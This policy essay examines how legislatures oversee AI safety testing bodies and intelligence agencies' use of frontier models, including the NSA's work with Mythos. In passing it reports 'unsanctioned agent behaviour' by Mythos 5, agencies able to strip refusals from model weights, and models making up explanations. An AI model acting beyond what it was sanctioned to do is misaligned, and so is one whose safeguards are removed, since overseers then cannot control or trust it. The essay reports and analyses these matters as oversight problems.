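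Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI has the prime minister's attention, and CAISI's supporters would like the same from the White House. But Parliament saw this advice because Burnham wanted to publicise it before Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and he could have kept an embarrassing letter private.

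### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI publishes a good deal for a body that works with intelligence agencies. It issues research papers, a report on trends in frontier AI, and free software for running tests. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that AISI has also described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. These publications let outside researchers look for errors in its methods.

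AISI does not publish everything it finds. When it set out its approach in 2024, it said it would release only some results, restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, and keep details of its methods secret so that developers could not manipulate the tests. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models but identified them only by colours, so readers could see that a model had weak safeguards but not which company had made it. AISI has since named models in many of its reports. A developer that dislikes what AISI publishes can decline to cooperate next time, which gives AISI a reason to be tactful.

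In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee asked the government for stronger governance and transparency at AISI. The committee was worried about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains too much influence over the officials meant to watch it. Parliament could check for capture most easily by comparing AISI's confidential findings with what it published, but no committee has a routine way to see the confidential findings.

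The Freedom of Information Act covers AISI through its parent department, which since July has been the Cabinet Office. A requester could probably get staff numbers or spending totals easily. Test results are harder to get, because the exemptions for commercial interests and for information connected with the intelligence agencies could both apply. The Cabinet Office also has a poor record on freedom of information requests, and in 2022 a Commons committee criticised how it managed them across government.

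A request in Australia shows how little officials may release after applying exemptions of this kind. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a briefing that asked ministers to note its plans for the country's new institute. The released version shows when the government would announce the institute and when officials wanted an answer, but much of the advice is blacked out under exemptions for cabinet documents and internal deliberation. An Australian legislator could not use it to judge whether the institute would have enough independence.

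### When AISI lost access to Anthropic's models

AISI has depended on developers' goodwill from the start. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Naming a company might shame it into cooperating, but it would not help if the company's own government had told it to refuse.

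Britain faced that problem in June 2026, when the American order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order led Anthropic to shut off both models for every customer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* said AISI was "locked out" but did not name a source. AISI had tested both models before their release, so at worst it lost the chance to keep studying them. Britain and other allies kept an older version, Mythos Preview.

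On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. In the Lords that June, a minister would say only that Britain was in touch with the Americans and watching closely.

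A clearer loss for AISI came on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and the company did not explain why. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the White House had asked Anthropic to refuse, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site summarising a Financial Times report. The site also reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment in August of the risks to Britain of losing access to the newest models.

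The Cabinet Office played down the problem, pointing out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But later that month the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

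In October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without naming the others. He was "very confident" that testing would continue, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the American government had not published its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

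Parliament helped bring some of this into the open. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Without that letter, the public would have had to rely on anonymous officials. But MPs could not make Anthropic hand over the model. A law requiring companies to let AISI test anything they sell in Britain would give Parliament more leverage. It would give less leverage over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners. A company could also keep a model out of Britain, and no British law can override an American export ban.

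Other parliaments have the same problem. On 7 July a Singaporean MP, Kenneth Tiong, asked whether his government thought Singapore needed continued access to frontier models. If it did, he asked how the government would secure that access against further American restrictions, and if it did not, what the alternatives were and how far behind the frontier the country could acceptably fall. The ministry replied that access was helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

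### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can legally compel developers to cooperate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

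A body with this much power over companies needs more oversight than AISI does, because it could use the power unfairly or fail to use it. A company that considers a fine unfair can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce it. But nobody has as strong an interest in suing the Commission for testing a dangerous model badly or not testing it.

The European Parliament has to watch for that kind of failure. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, so members of the Parliament can question the commissioner in charge, and two parliamentary committees run a joint working group on how the Commission is applying the AI Act. The Parliament also shares control of the EU budget with the member states. Its strongest sanction, a vote of censure, removes the whole Commission and needs a two-thirds majority, so it is not a practical response to one weak office. By August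 2028, two years after the Office's enforcement powers take effect, the act requires the Commission to report to the Parliament on whether the Office has enough powers and resources.

The European Parliament may not see the evidence it needs, because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it gets from developers. The European Court of Auditors has a treaty right to any document it needs for an audit, and could use that right to examine whether the AI Office has enough qualified testers. In May 2024, when the Office had barely started work, the auditors published an audit of spending that criticised the Commission's coordination of AI investment across the EU.

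Anyone living in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman about bad administration, such as an unjustified refusal to release a document. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files but cannot force it to act. In January 2022 the Ombudsman criticised the Commission's handling of a request for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission still did not produce them, and a court did not annul its refusal until May 2025. A complaint about a secret AI test could take as long, and developers might have replaced the model several times by then.

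Even these powers would not have solved Britain's problem in June 2026. When the American order cut off European users, the Commission could only protest that the measures should not discriminate against partners. It can fine Anthropic for breaking EU law, but it has no authority over the US government.

The AI Act also exempts AI that governments use solely for national security, so the AI Office cannot inspect how European intelligence agencies use models. National bodies have to do that. In the Netherlands, an independent review committee, the CTIVD, has direct access to the intelligence services' computer systems. In 2022 it reported on the automated tools they used to search public websites, social media and leaked data, and concluded that the law did not provide adequate safeguards for tools this powerful. Its direct access allowed it to examine how the services were using the tools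 without the suppliers' cooperation.

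## Who checks the intelligence and defence agencies that use frontier AI?

The Dutch committee can inspect the intelligence services' computer systems. No American body outside the executive branch has similar standing access to the NSA or the Pentagon. Congress mostly depends on what the agencies tell it, and the president's main order on frontier AI does not require them to tell Congress anything.

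### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about protecting government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers who use AI. Section 3 deals with the models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to develop a secret benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

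The benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The agencies choose a threshold, and the NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the text on the White House website does not list it among those the director must consult about a particular model.

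A developer that disagrees with the result has little recourse. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and Budd read the order as leaving that choice to the NSA's director. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't stop the NSA from labelling it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

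Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since that period comes before the early release to partners. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing.

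The order doesn't require any report to Congress, so the NSA doesn't have to tell legislators how many models it has tested, which ones it has designated or how often developers disputed the result. The intelligence committees can still ask for this information because intelligence agencies have a general duty to keep them informed, but an NSA lawyer could argue that rating a commercial product is not an intelligence activity.

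The order also avoided the budget process. It relies on money that Congress has already appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, the order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the department had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. If the administration had needed new funds, officials would have had to tell appropriators what the clearinghouse and the benchmark were for and who would run them.

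Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs the agencies to use the same models and make the most advanced ones "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems must be reliable, controllable and operate within the law, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum leaves the agencies to check this themselves. The NSA therefore judges how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are while under instructions to use such models.

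### An unpublished framework

The benchmark and the framework were due on 1 August. The White House finished the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner wrote about it. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or which companies had agreed to it.

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland in August. He said a person would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with surveillance law. But he did not say which models the agency already used, which companies it was talking to or whether any of them had lent it an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean several different arrangements, from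 a loan for security tests to a copy inside a government network. A legislator who hears only that the agency has access to a model would not know which of these it has.

There is at least one known gap. In August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Agencies can download and test these models without permission, but only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back. Testing before release may therefore matter most for open-weight models.

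Critics argue that the programme is voluntary only in name. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, and it told the government who the partners were. The wider launch followed in July, after Axios reported that the administration had given it a "green light". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the president now controls releases without explicit authority from Congress.

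The centre is a liberal think tank that firmly opposes Trump. Some of its examples are hypothetical, such as a White House that gives the Republican Party early access to a model but not the Democrats. OpenAI could also have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The order's ban on licensing did not prevent that, because the Commerce Department used export controls instead. The centre concedes that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. Outsiders cannot judge, because the administration has published neither its framework nor its evidence.

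The agencies can publish a conclusion when they want to. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office jointly confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but did not say which systems were affected. Keeping that detail secret makes sense while engineers fix the weaknesses. But banks and members of Congress without access to the assessment have to trust the agencies' conclusion.

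### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which moved in February 2026 to cut off Anthropic and make its suppliers do the same. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model anyway. One of its two sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. The military was therefore expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while telling a court that they threatened national security.

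In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help adapt Mythos to specialised uses. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware noted that the sources did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations. The *New York Times* later described the work as experimental, reporting that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and studying how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

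The difference between these accounts matters for oversight because finding a security flaw in a foreign network, spying through it and using it to shut down a power station may fall under different laws and be reported to different committees. General Joshua Rudd runs both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's attacks on computer networks. The Pentagon must tell the armed services committees about certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but that duty covers the operation, so the notice could leave out any AI model used to plan it.

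The June order that led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer came three days after the models' release. According to DW, it barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. One person told Defense One that some analysts were notified on a Friday, and a second said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

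By August the administration had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA's access, but a Commerce Department letter to a private company had temporarily disrupted the work of the country's largest intelligence agency. An official who experienced this would have good reason to want a copy of the model that nobody else could switch off. Such a copy would make the NSA's work less vulnerable to disruption, but it would also stop the supplier from seeing how the agency uses the model.

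The legal basis for the June order remains disputed. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, the government's use of export controls on the model was unprecedented. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Congress did not vote on the ban, and senators had to ask about such restrictions by letter in August.

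### What Warner said about a private briefing

That June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, brought up Mythos at a banking committee hearing. Capacity reported that he said it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and that he attributed the claim to Rudd.

*The Economist* quoted the remark, which spread widely online, and many people took it to mean that an AI system had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, then posted a correction from an unnamed American official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the agency's own testers had tried to break into internal networks in an authorised exercise. The testers had since lost access to Mythos, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

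An anonymous official, perhaps the same one who gave the earlier account, confirmed to the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together and that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The model found some of them within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

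A tester can find a vulnerability without breaking into the system, and an authorised tester may start with network maps or passwords that an outsider would lack. To decide how alarmed to be, a legislator would need to know which systems the team tested, what access it began with, how much its human members did and whether Mythos found anything that older tools would have missed. Neither Warner's sentence nor the officials' corrections included this information.

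Warner's disclosure was still useful, because nobody in government had announced that an AI model had found vulnerabilities in classified networks, and the officials who corrected him confirmed that it had. He also had more freedom to speak than an ordinary official, since the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, although their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. Warner repeated what a general had told him in private, whereas Wyden had kept quiet in public about Clapper's false answer in 2013.

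But the correction also deserves caution, because it came from anonymous sources whose agencies had an interest in sounding secure. The public had no document to help it decide between a senator's memory of a briefing and an official's memory of a test. The original version also came out first, and an expert told Straight Arrow News that corrections rarely spread as far as the false claim.

A committee could find out more by obtaining the testers' report and having its own cleared specialists read it. That depends on the agencies' cooperation, which Senator Warner has not always had. In 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office cancelled Warner's planned visit to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The visit was classified, but Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with no government job, had learned of it. Warner had made about a dozen similar visits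 to intelligence agencies before, according to Senator Warner's office (2025).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in January 2026. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its models were already running on classified networks. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to most military uses but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

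Amodei defended the surveillance ban by arguing that the law had not caught up with the technology, because a powerful model can combine the scattered records that agencies buy without a warrant into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On the weapons ban, he said that today's models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence.

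The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department had its own policy on autonomous weapons. They objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led its side of the talks. He and other officials warned that commanders could not wait for a supplier's approval in an emergency.

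The Pentagon had the stronger argument on principle. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid something the country needs. But "lawful" is a weak standard where Congress has written few rules, and the government's lawyers decide what it means, sometimes in secret, as John Yoo's opinions on wiretapping showed. Amodei described an actual gap in the statutes when he raised the issue of purchased data, and the Pentagon's assurances did not close it.

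On 27 February, after Anthropic refused a final offer, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws with different routes for appeal.

The courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In late March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked much of the government's action, finding that it had probably punished the company for criticising the government in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law because it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict. The August ruling against the blacklist also favoured Anthropic.

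Even if the company wins everything, the Pentagon will still be free to buy a model from someone with fewer objections.

### Can a supplier's terms replace law?

Within months, the Pentagon had found such suppliers, making deals with seven companies for its classified networks. Unlike a statute, which binds an agency whichever product it uses, Anthropic's terms bound the Pentagon only as long as it chose to use Claude.

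A supplier can also change its mind about what it will allow. Contracts come up for renewal, investors want revenue, and a government that can blacklist a company has leverage in negotiations. The two sides can agree on exceptions privately. The NSA obtained what Defense One called "carveouts" from Anthropic, but the details are not public. Anthropic may have had good reasons for them, since finding weaknesses in an adversary's network is quite different from spying on Americans. But the public learned of the arrangement from reporters, and a legislator who wanted to know what it allowed would have to ask the agency or the company.

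The people with the most at stake are not parties to an agency's contract with an AI company. If the agency breaks that contract by using the model to search for protesters, the company can complain or withdraw its service, but the protesters can do neither.

Contract terms have some advantages. A company can write them much faster than Congress can pass a bill, and it knows what its model does badly. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, which works even when no inspector is present. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for a tool with very few refusals suggests that officials notice these refusals. But refusals are unreliable, and an agency that has the weights can remove them.

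Anthropic's refusal was most useful in alerting legislators that the Pentagon had rejected two specific restrictions and that there was a gap in the law on purchased data. Congress has so far neither written the restrictions into statute nor rejected them after a debate.

### Model weights in government laboratories

Los Alamos is the clearest known case of a government laboratory holding the weights of a closed American model. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, and said that researchers with security clearances would advise on work involving nuclear weapons.

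OpenAI released o3, the model that Venado runs, to the public in April 2025, so by late 2026 it was well behind the best models. The risk of theft or misuse is therefore smaller than for a copy of Mythos 5. But the arrangement could be a template for newer models. A committee would want to know whether the laboratory can retrain o3, keeps a record of what staff ask it, and must destroy the weights when the agreement ends.

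The other laboratories' known arrangements are different. In 2025, Lawrence Livermore bought access to Claude as a service from Anthropic for up to 10,000 staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the laboratories' parent agency, has tested whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It also worked with Anthropic on a classifier that flags suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons. Neither project required the government to own the model. Scientists at Argonne, an Energy Department laboratory that does mostly open research, have been training their own model for scientific work, but it is much smaller than the frontier models.

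Nobody outside the government and the companies can say whether the NSA or the Pentagon also holds model weights. A model on a classified network must run from weights stored on that network, but the company may have encrypted them or kept control of the machines.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect the laboratories' nuclear facilities and publish its recommendations. It deals with radiation, fire and other dangers to workers and the public, so its remit probably doesn't cover an AI model that gives a weapons designer bad advice. The armed services committees are best placed to ask about Venado.

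### What Congress has to work with

Congress's most useful rules on military AI so far require the Pentagon to report to it. Since 2023 the defence secretary has had to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the department's policy on autonomous weapons. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons, and the secretary can rewrite it. A law passed a year later also requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

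The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that could match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. The committee must consider how the military would adopt such systems and keep them under human control, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee and the team that will assess the Pentagon's AI models should give legislators a regular source of information that they now lack. But both are inside the department and will mostly depend on what its own programme offices tell them.

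The rules for 2027 were not yet law in early December. The Senate's intelligence bill would require reports on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them, which would come closer than any existing statute to covering a case like Mythos at the NSA. Negotiators on the defence bill were busy with a different AI question, whether to tighten controls on the sale of advanced chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Public anger about Nvidia's sales had won those provisions powerful supporters in both parties, but no comparable scandal had built support for reports on the agencies' own use of AI.

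Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. They and their allies outside Congress have said they will examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, AI companies' safety incidents, and the administration's chip policy. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there will be.

Democrats in Congress have not agreed on who should oversee these agencies' use of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Senate Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports the idea. A single committee could follow a model from CAISI's tests to the NSA and on to Los Alamos, which no existing committee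 can easily do. But its members and staff would need the right clearances, and the intelligence committees would be reluctant to share their access.

A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions. Its members want to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. This could help in the first few days after an accident. But a caucus can't issue subpoenas, and contacts inside an intelligence agency can't lawfully share classified information with its members over the phone.

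### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has put an intelligence chief, Clayton, in charge of AI policy as chair of the Super Intelligence Force. His vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

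The White House has released little about the force, so its charter is known mainly from press reports. It is to study the risks that AI poses to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as the danger of biological attacks. It is also to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

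It has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement on 4 October. The report must cover cybersecurity, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible costs of excessive regulation. Civil liberties is the subject closest to the agencies' own use of AI. But Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Hegseth runs the Pentagon, and Michael led the effort to remove Anthropic's restrictions, so they would be writing about limits on themselves.

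One argument for putting Clayton in charge is that he can read the classified test results and settle disputes between agencies that a civilian office like CAISI could not. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the agencies have wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models because of the cyber risks. Clayton, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way financial regulators manage risk. But financial regulators get their powers from statutes, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped draft the bill to fund CAISI, objected that Clayton's force lacked a lasting strategy with Congress's authority.

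The force's public work has so far focused on the companies. On 3 December it met the six that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of independent board members by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The NSA and the Pentagon have not promised to let an outside auditor examine how they use these companies' models.

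Congress may have trouble getting the force's report. No known rule requires the White House to send it to the committees or publish an unclassified version. As director of national intelligence, Clayton has duties to the intelligence committees, and they can call him to testify more easily than they could a White House adviser. But he could argue that what he wrote for Trump as head of the force is confidential advice to the president.

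## Does AI make the old controls weaker?

Legislatures designed most of their controls on secret agencies when people did nearly all of the work. A committee could find those people's salaries in a budget, a judge could ask them to justify their decisions, and they sometimes told reporters what they had seen. If AI models do more of the work, committees, judges and reporters may all learn less about what an agency does.

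### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes this argument most fully in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first black box is official secrecy, which hides what an agency does. The second is the AI system the agency uses behind that secrecy. A model's answer depends on many internal values, and no single value corresponds to a reason, so even its developers often can't explain why it picked out one person rather than another. Deeks wants agencies to act lawfully and competently, answer for their mistakes and justify their decisions, and she thinks opaque systems make all of this harder to check.

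Government lawyers do much of the checking in areas that courts rarely reach. The Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values* describes how these lawyers may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether the government collected some of it without a required warrant. Influence therefore shifts to the engineers who decide what the system should prioritise. In 2003 Jack Goldsmith could find the mistakes in John Yoo's opinions on wiretapping by reading them, which he could not have done with a model's weights.

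Members of Congress may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI, or why an AI-powered weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Courts hear few national security cases and usually defer to the executive. Deeks also expects leaks and rivalry between agencies to restrain officials less, and worries that the few people able to judge a system will fall into groupthink. When something goes wrong, the agency, the contractor and the people who trained the model can blame one another. She calls this "double unaccountability", because secrecy already makes it hard to find out who was responsible.

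Deeks's remedies mostly adapt existing law. Her main model is the covert action statute. Under her proposal, the president would have to approve high-risk uses of AI personally, after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. *The Double Black Box*, her article in Just Security, also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and reports like those Congress already gets on offensive cyber operations. She would also enlist allies, technology companies and state governments, since they sometimes know what an agency is doing and can withhold their help. She expects less from the courts, and in a lecture described in Handrinos (2026), *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, she doubted that treaties would achieve much.

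Deeks defended these ideas in a podcast with another law professor, Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*). Rozenshtein objected that a president's signature doesn't explain the model. An official could tell a committee that the error rate was low without knowing why the system chose a particular target. Deeks accepted that Congress probably can't inspect the model directly. But she argued that officials who expect to be asked for an explanation have a reason to choose systems that provide one, and that Congress can cut off funding until a system becomes more accurate. She also conceded that a model may make up its explanation.

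Rozenshtein pointed out that people do this too, sometimes without realising it. Deeks replied that a committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the answers make sense. That is true, but an auditor can test a model in a way that nobody can test an official, by giving it the same case a thousand times and changing one detail each time to find out what affects the answer. The auditor would need access to the same version of the model, and an agency can refuse that on security grounds. Ordinary secrecy may therefore be a bigger obstacle to oversight than the opacity of the model.

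In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) argued that the covert action law would be hard to apply to AI in practice because it assumes separate operations that a president can approve and report one at a time. An AI system on a battlefield may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, so Congress would first have to decide which ones it wanted to hear about.

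### A large capability on a small budget line

Congress could shut down Total Information Awareness because it was a research programme with its own office and budget. An agency that already has a general-purpose model could attempt similar analysis without asking for a new office or budget.

Some invented figures illustrate how little it might cost to have a model summarize intercepted messages. If an intelligence analyst costs $200,000 a year and reads 200 messages a day for 220 days, a thousand analysts cost $200 million a year and read 44 million messages. If a model costs $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $25 per million it writes, reading a 1,000-token message and writing a 200-token summary costs one cent, or $440,000 for all 44 million messages.

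The agency would also need secure computers and people to run them. If the computers cost $10 million a year and 30 specialists cost $300,000 each, the total would be about $19 million, roughly a tenth of what the analysts cost. Having analysts recheck one message in 20 would require 50 of them and add another $10 million. The project would still cost less than 0.04% of the $78.1 billion that Congress appropriated for the national intelligence programme in fiscal year 2026.

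A thousand new analysts would be hard to hide from a committee because they need offices and security clearances. Intelligence authorisation acts have often capped staff numbers as well as money, and a model would not count towards a staff cap. Little is publicly known about what agencies actually pay for models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) gives the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract as $200 million, but that figure doesn't show how much the Pentagon used the model or what for.

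The main reply is that AI on a very large scale needs computers and electricity that are hard to hide. If the imaginary agency wanted to read a thousand times as many messages, the model alone would cost $440 million a year. Training a new frontier model would need far more computing power than the agency's existing machines are likely to have. The NSA had trouble hiding a much smaller facility, its data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, which was designed to draw about 65 megawatts. Congress publicly approved money to build it. The NSA did not want the city to release the centre's water bills, because outsiders could use them to estimate its computing power, but *The Salt Lake Tribune* obtained them in 2014.

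This reply is convincing when a government trains its own model, but much less so when it rents one. In 2020 the CIA awarded five companies a cloud computing contract for the intelligence agencies, potentially worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. A budget line for a contract like that could cover payroll software, satellite images and a model that reads Americans' emails. The committees can ask for a breakdown, but they have to know that they need one.

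### Rules for data the government already has

The few American rules on data an agency already has mostly cover how long it may keep the data, whose names it must hide and who may search it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models weaken all three kinds of rules.

Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. In the past, staff had time to write such justifications for only a small part of what they collected. A model could draft them for nearly everything, leaving an official to sign them in bulk, and agencies would then delete much less even with the five-year limit still in place.

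Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency records the request. A model might work out the name from the details in several reports, without anyone making a request. Researchers have already used AI agents to match anonymous online accounts to LinkedIn profiles and to identify some people in a set of redacted interviews, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

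AI also weakens rules on search terms, because a model can search by meaning and can write and refine its own terms. The rules are looser under Executive Order 12333, which covers most American spying abroad, and no court supervises the collection. One NSA programme recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Staff could have listened to only a tiny fraction of those calls, but a model could transcribe and search all of them.

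Agencies can avoid even some of the limits on collection by buying data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended its protection of phone location records to cover even short periods, but the government says such rulings apply when it compels a company to hand over data, not when it buys the data. A 2022 report from the intelligence director's office, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, warned that purchased data could expose "sensitive and intimate information".

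These are strong arguments, but they are mostly about how existing rules are worded. Congress can write a rule about the result, such as a ban on using stored messages to compile lists of protesters, whatever tool produces the list. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on filters suggests that judges can sometimes extend an old rule to a new method. Software can also enforce some rules better than a memo can, for instance by withholding an American's name until a supervisor enters an approval. An agency could get around the rule by removing that restriction, but someone would have to change the software.

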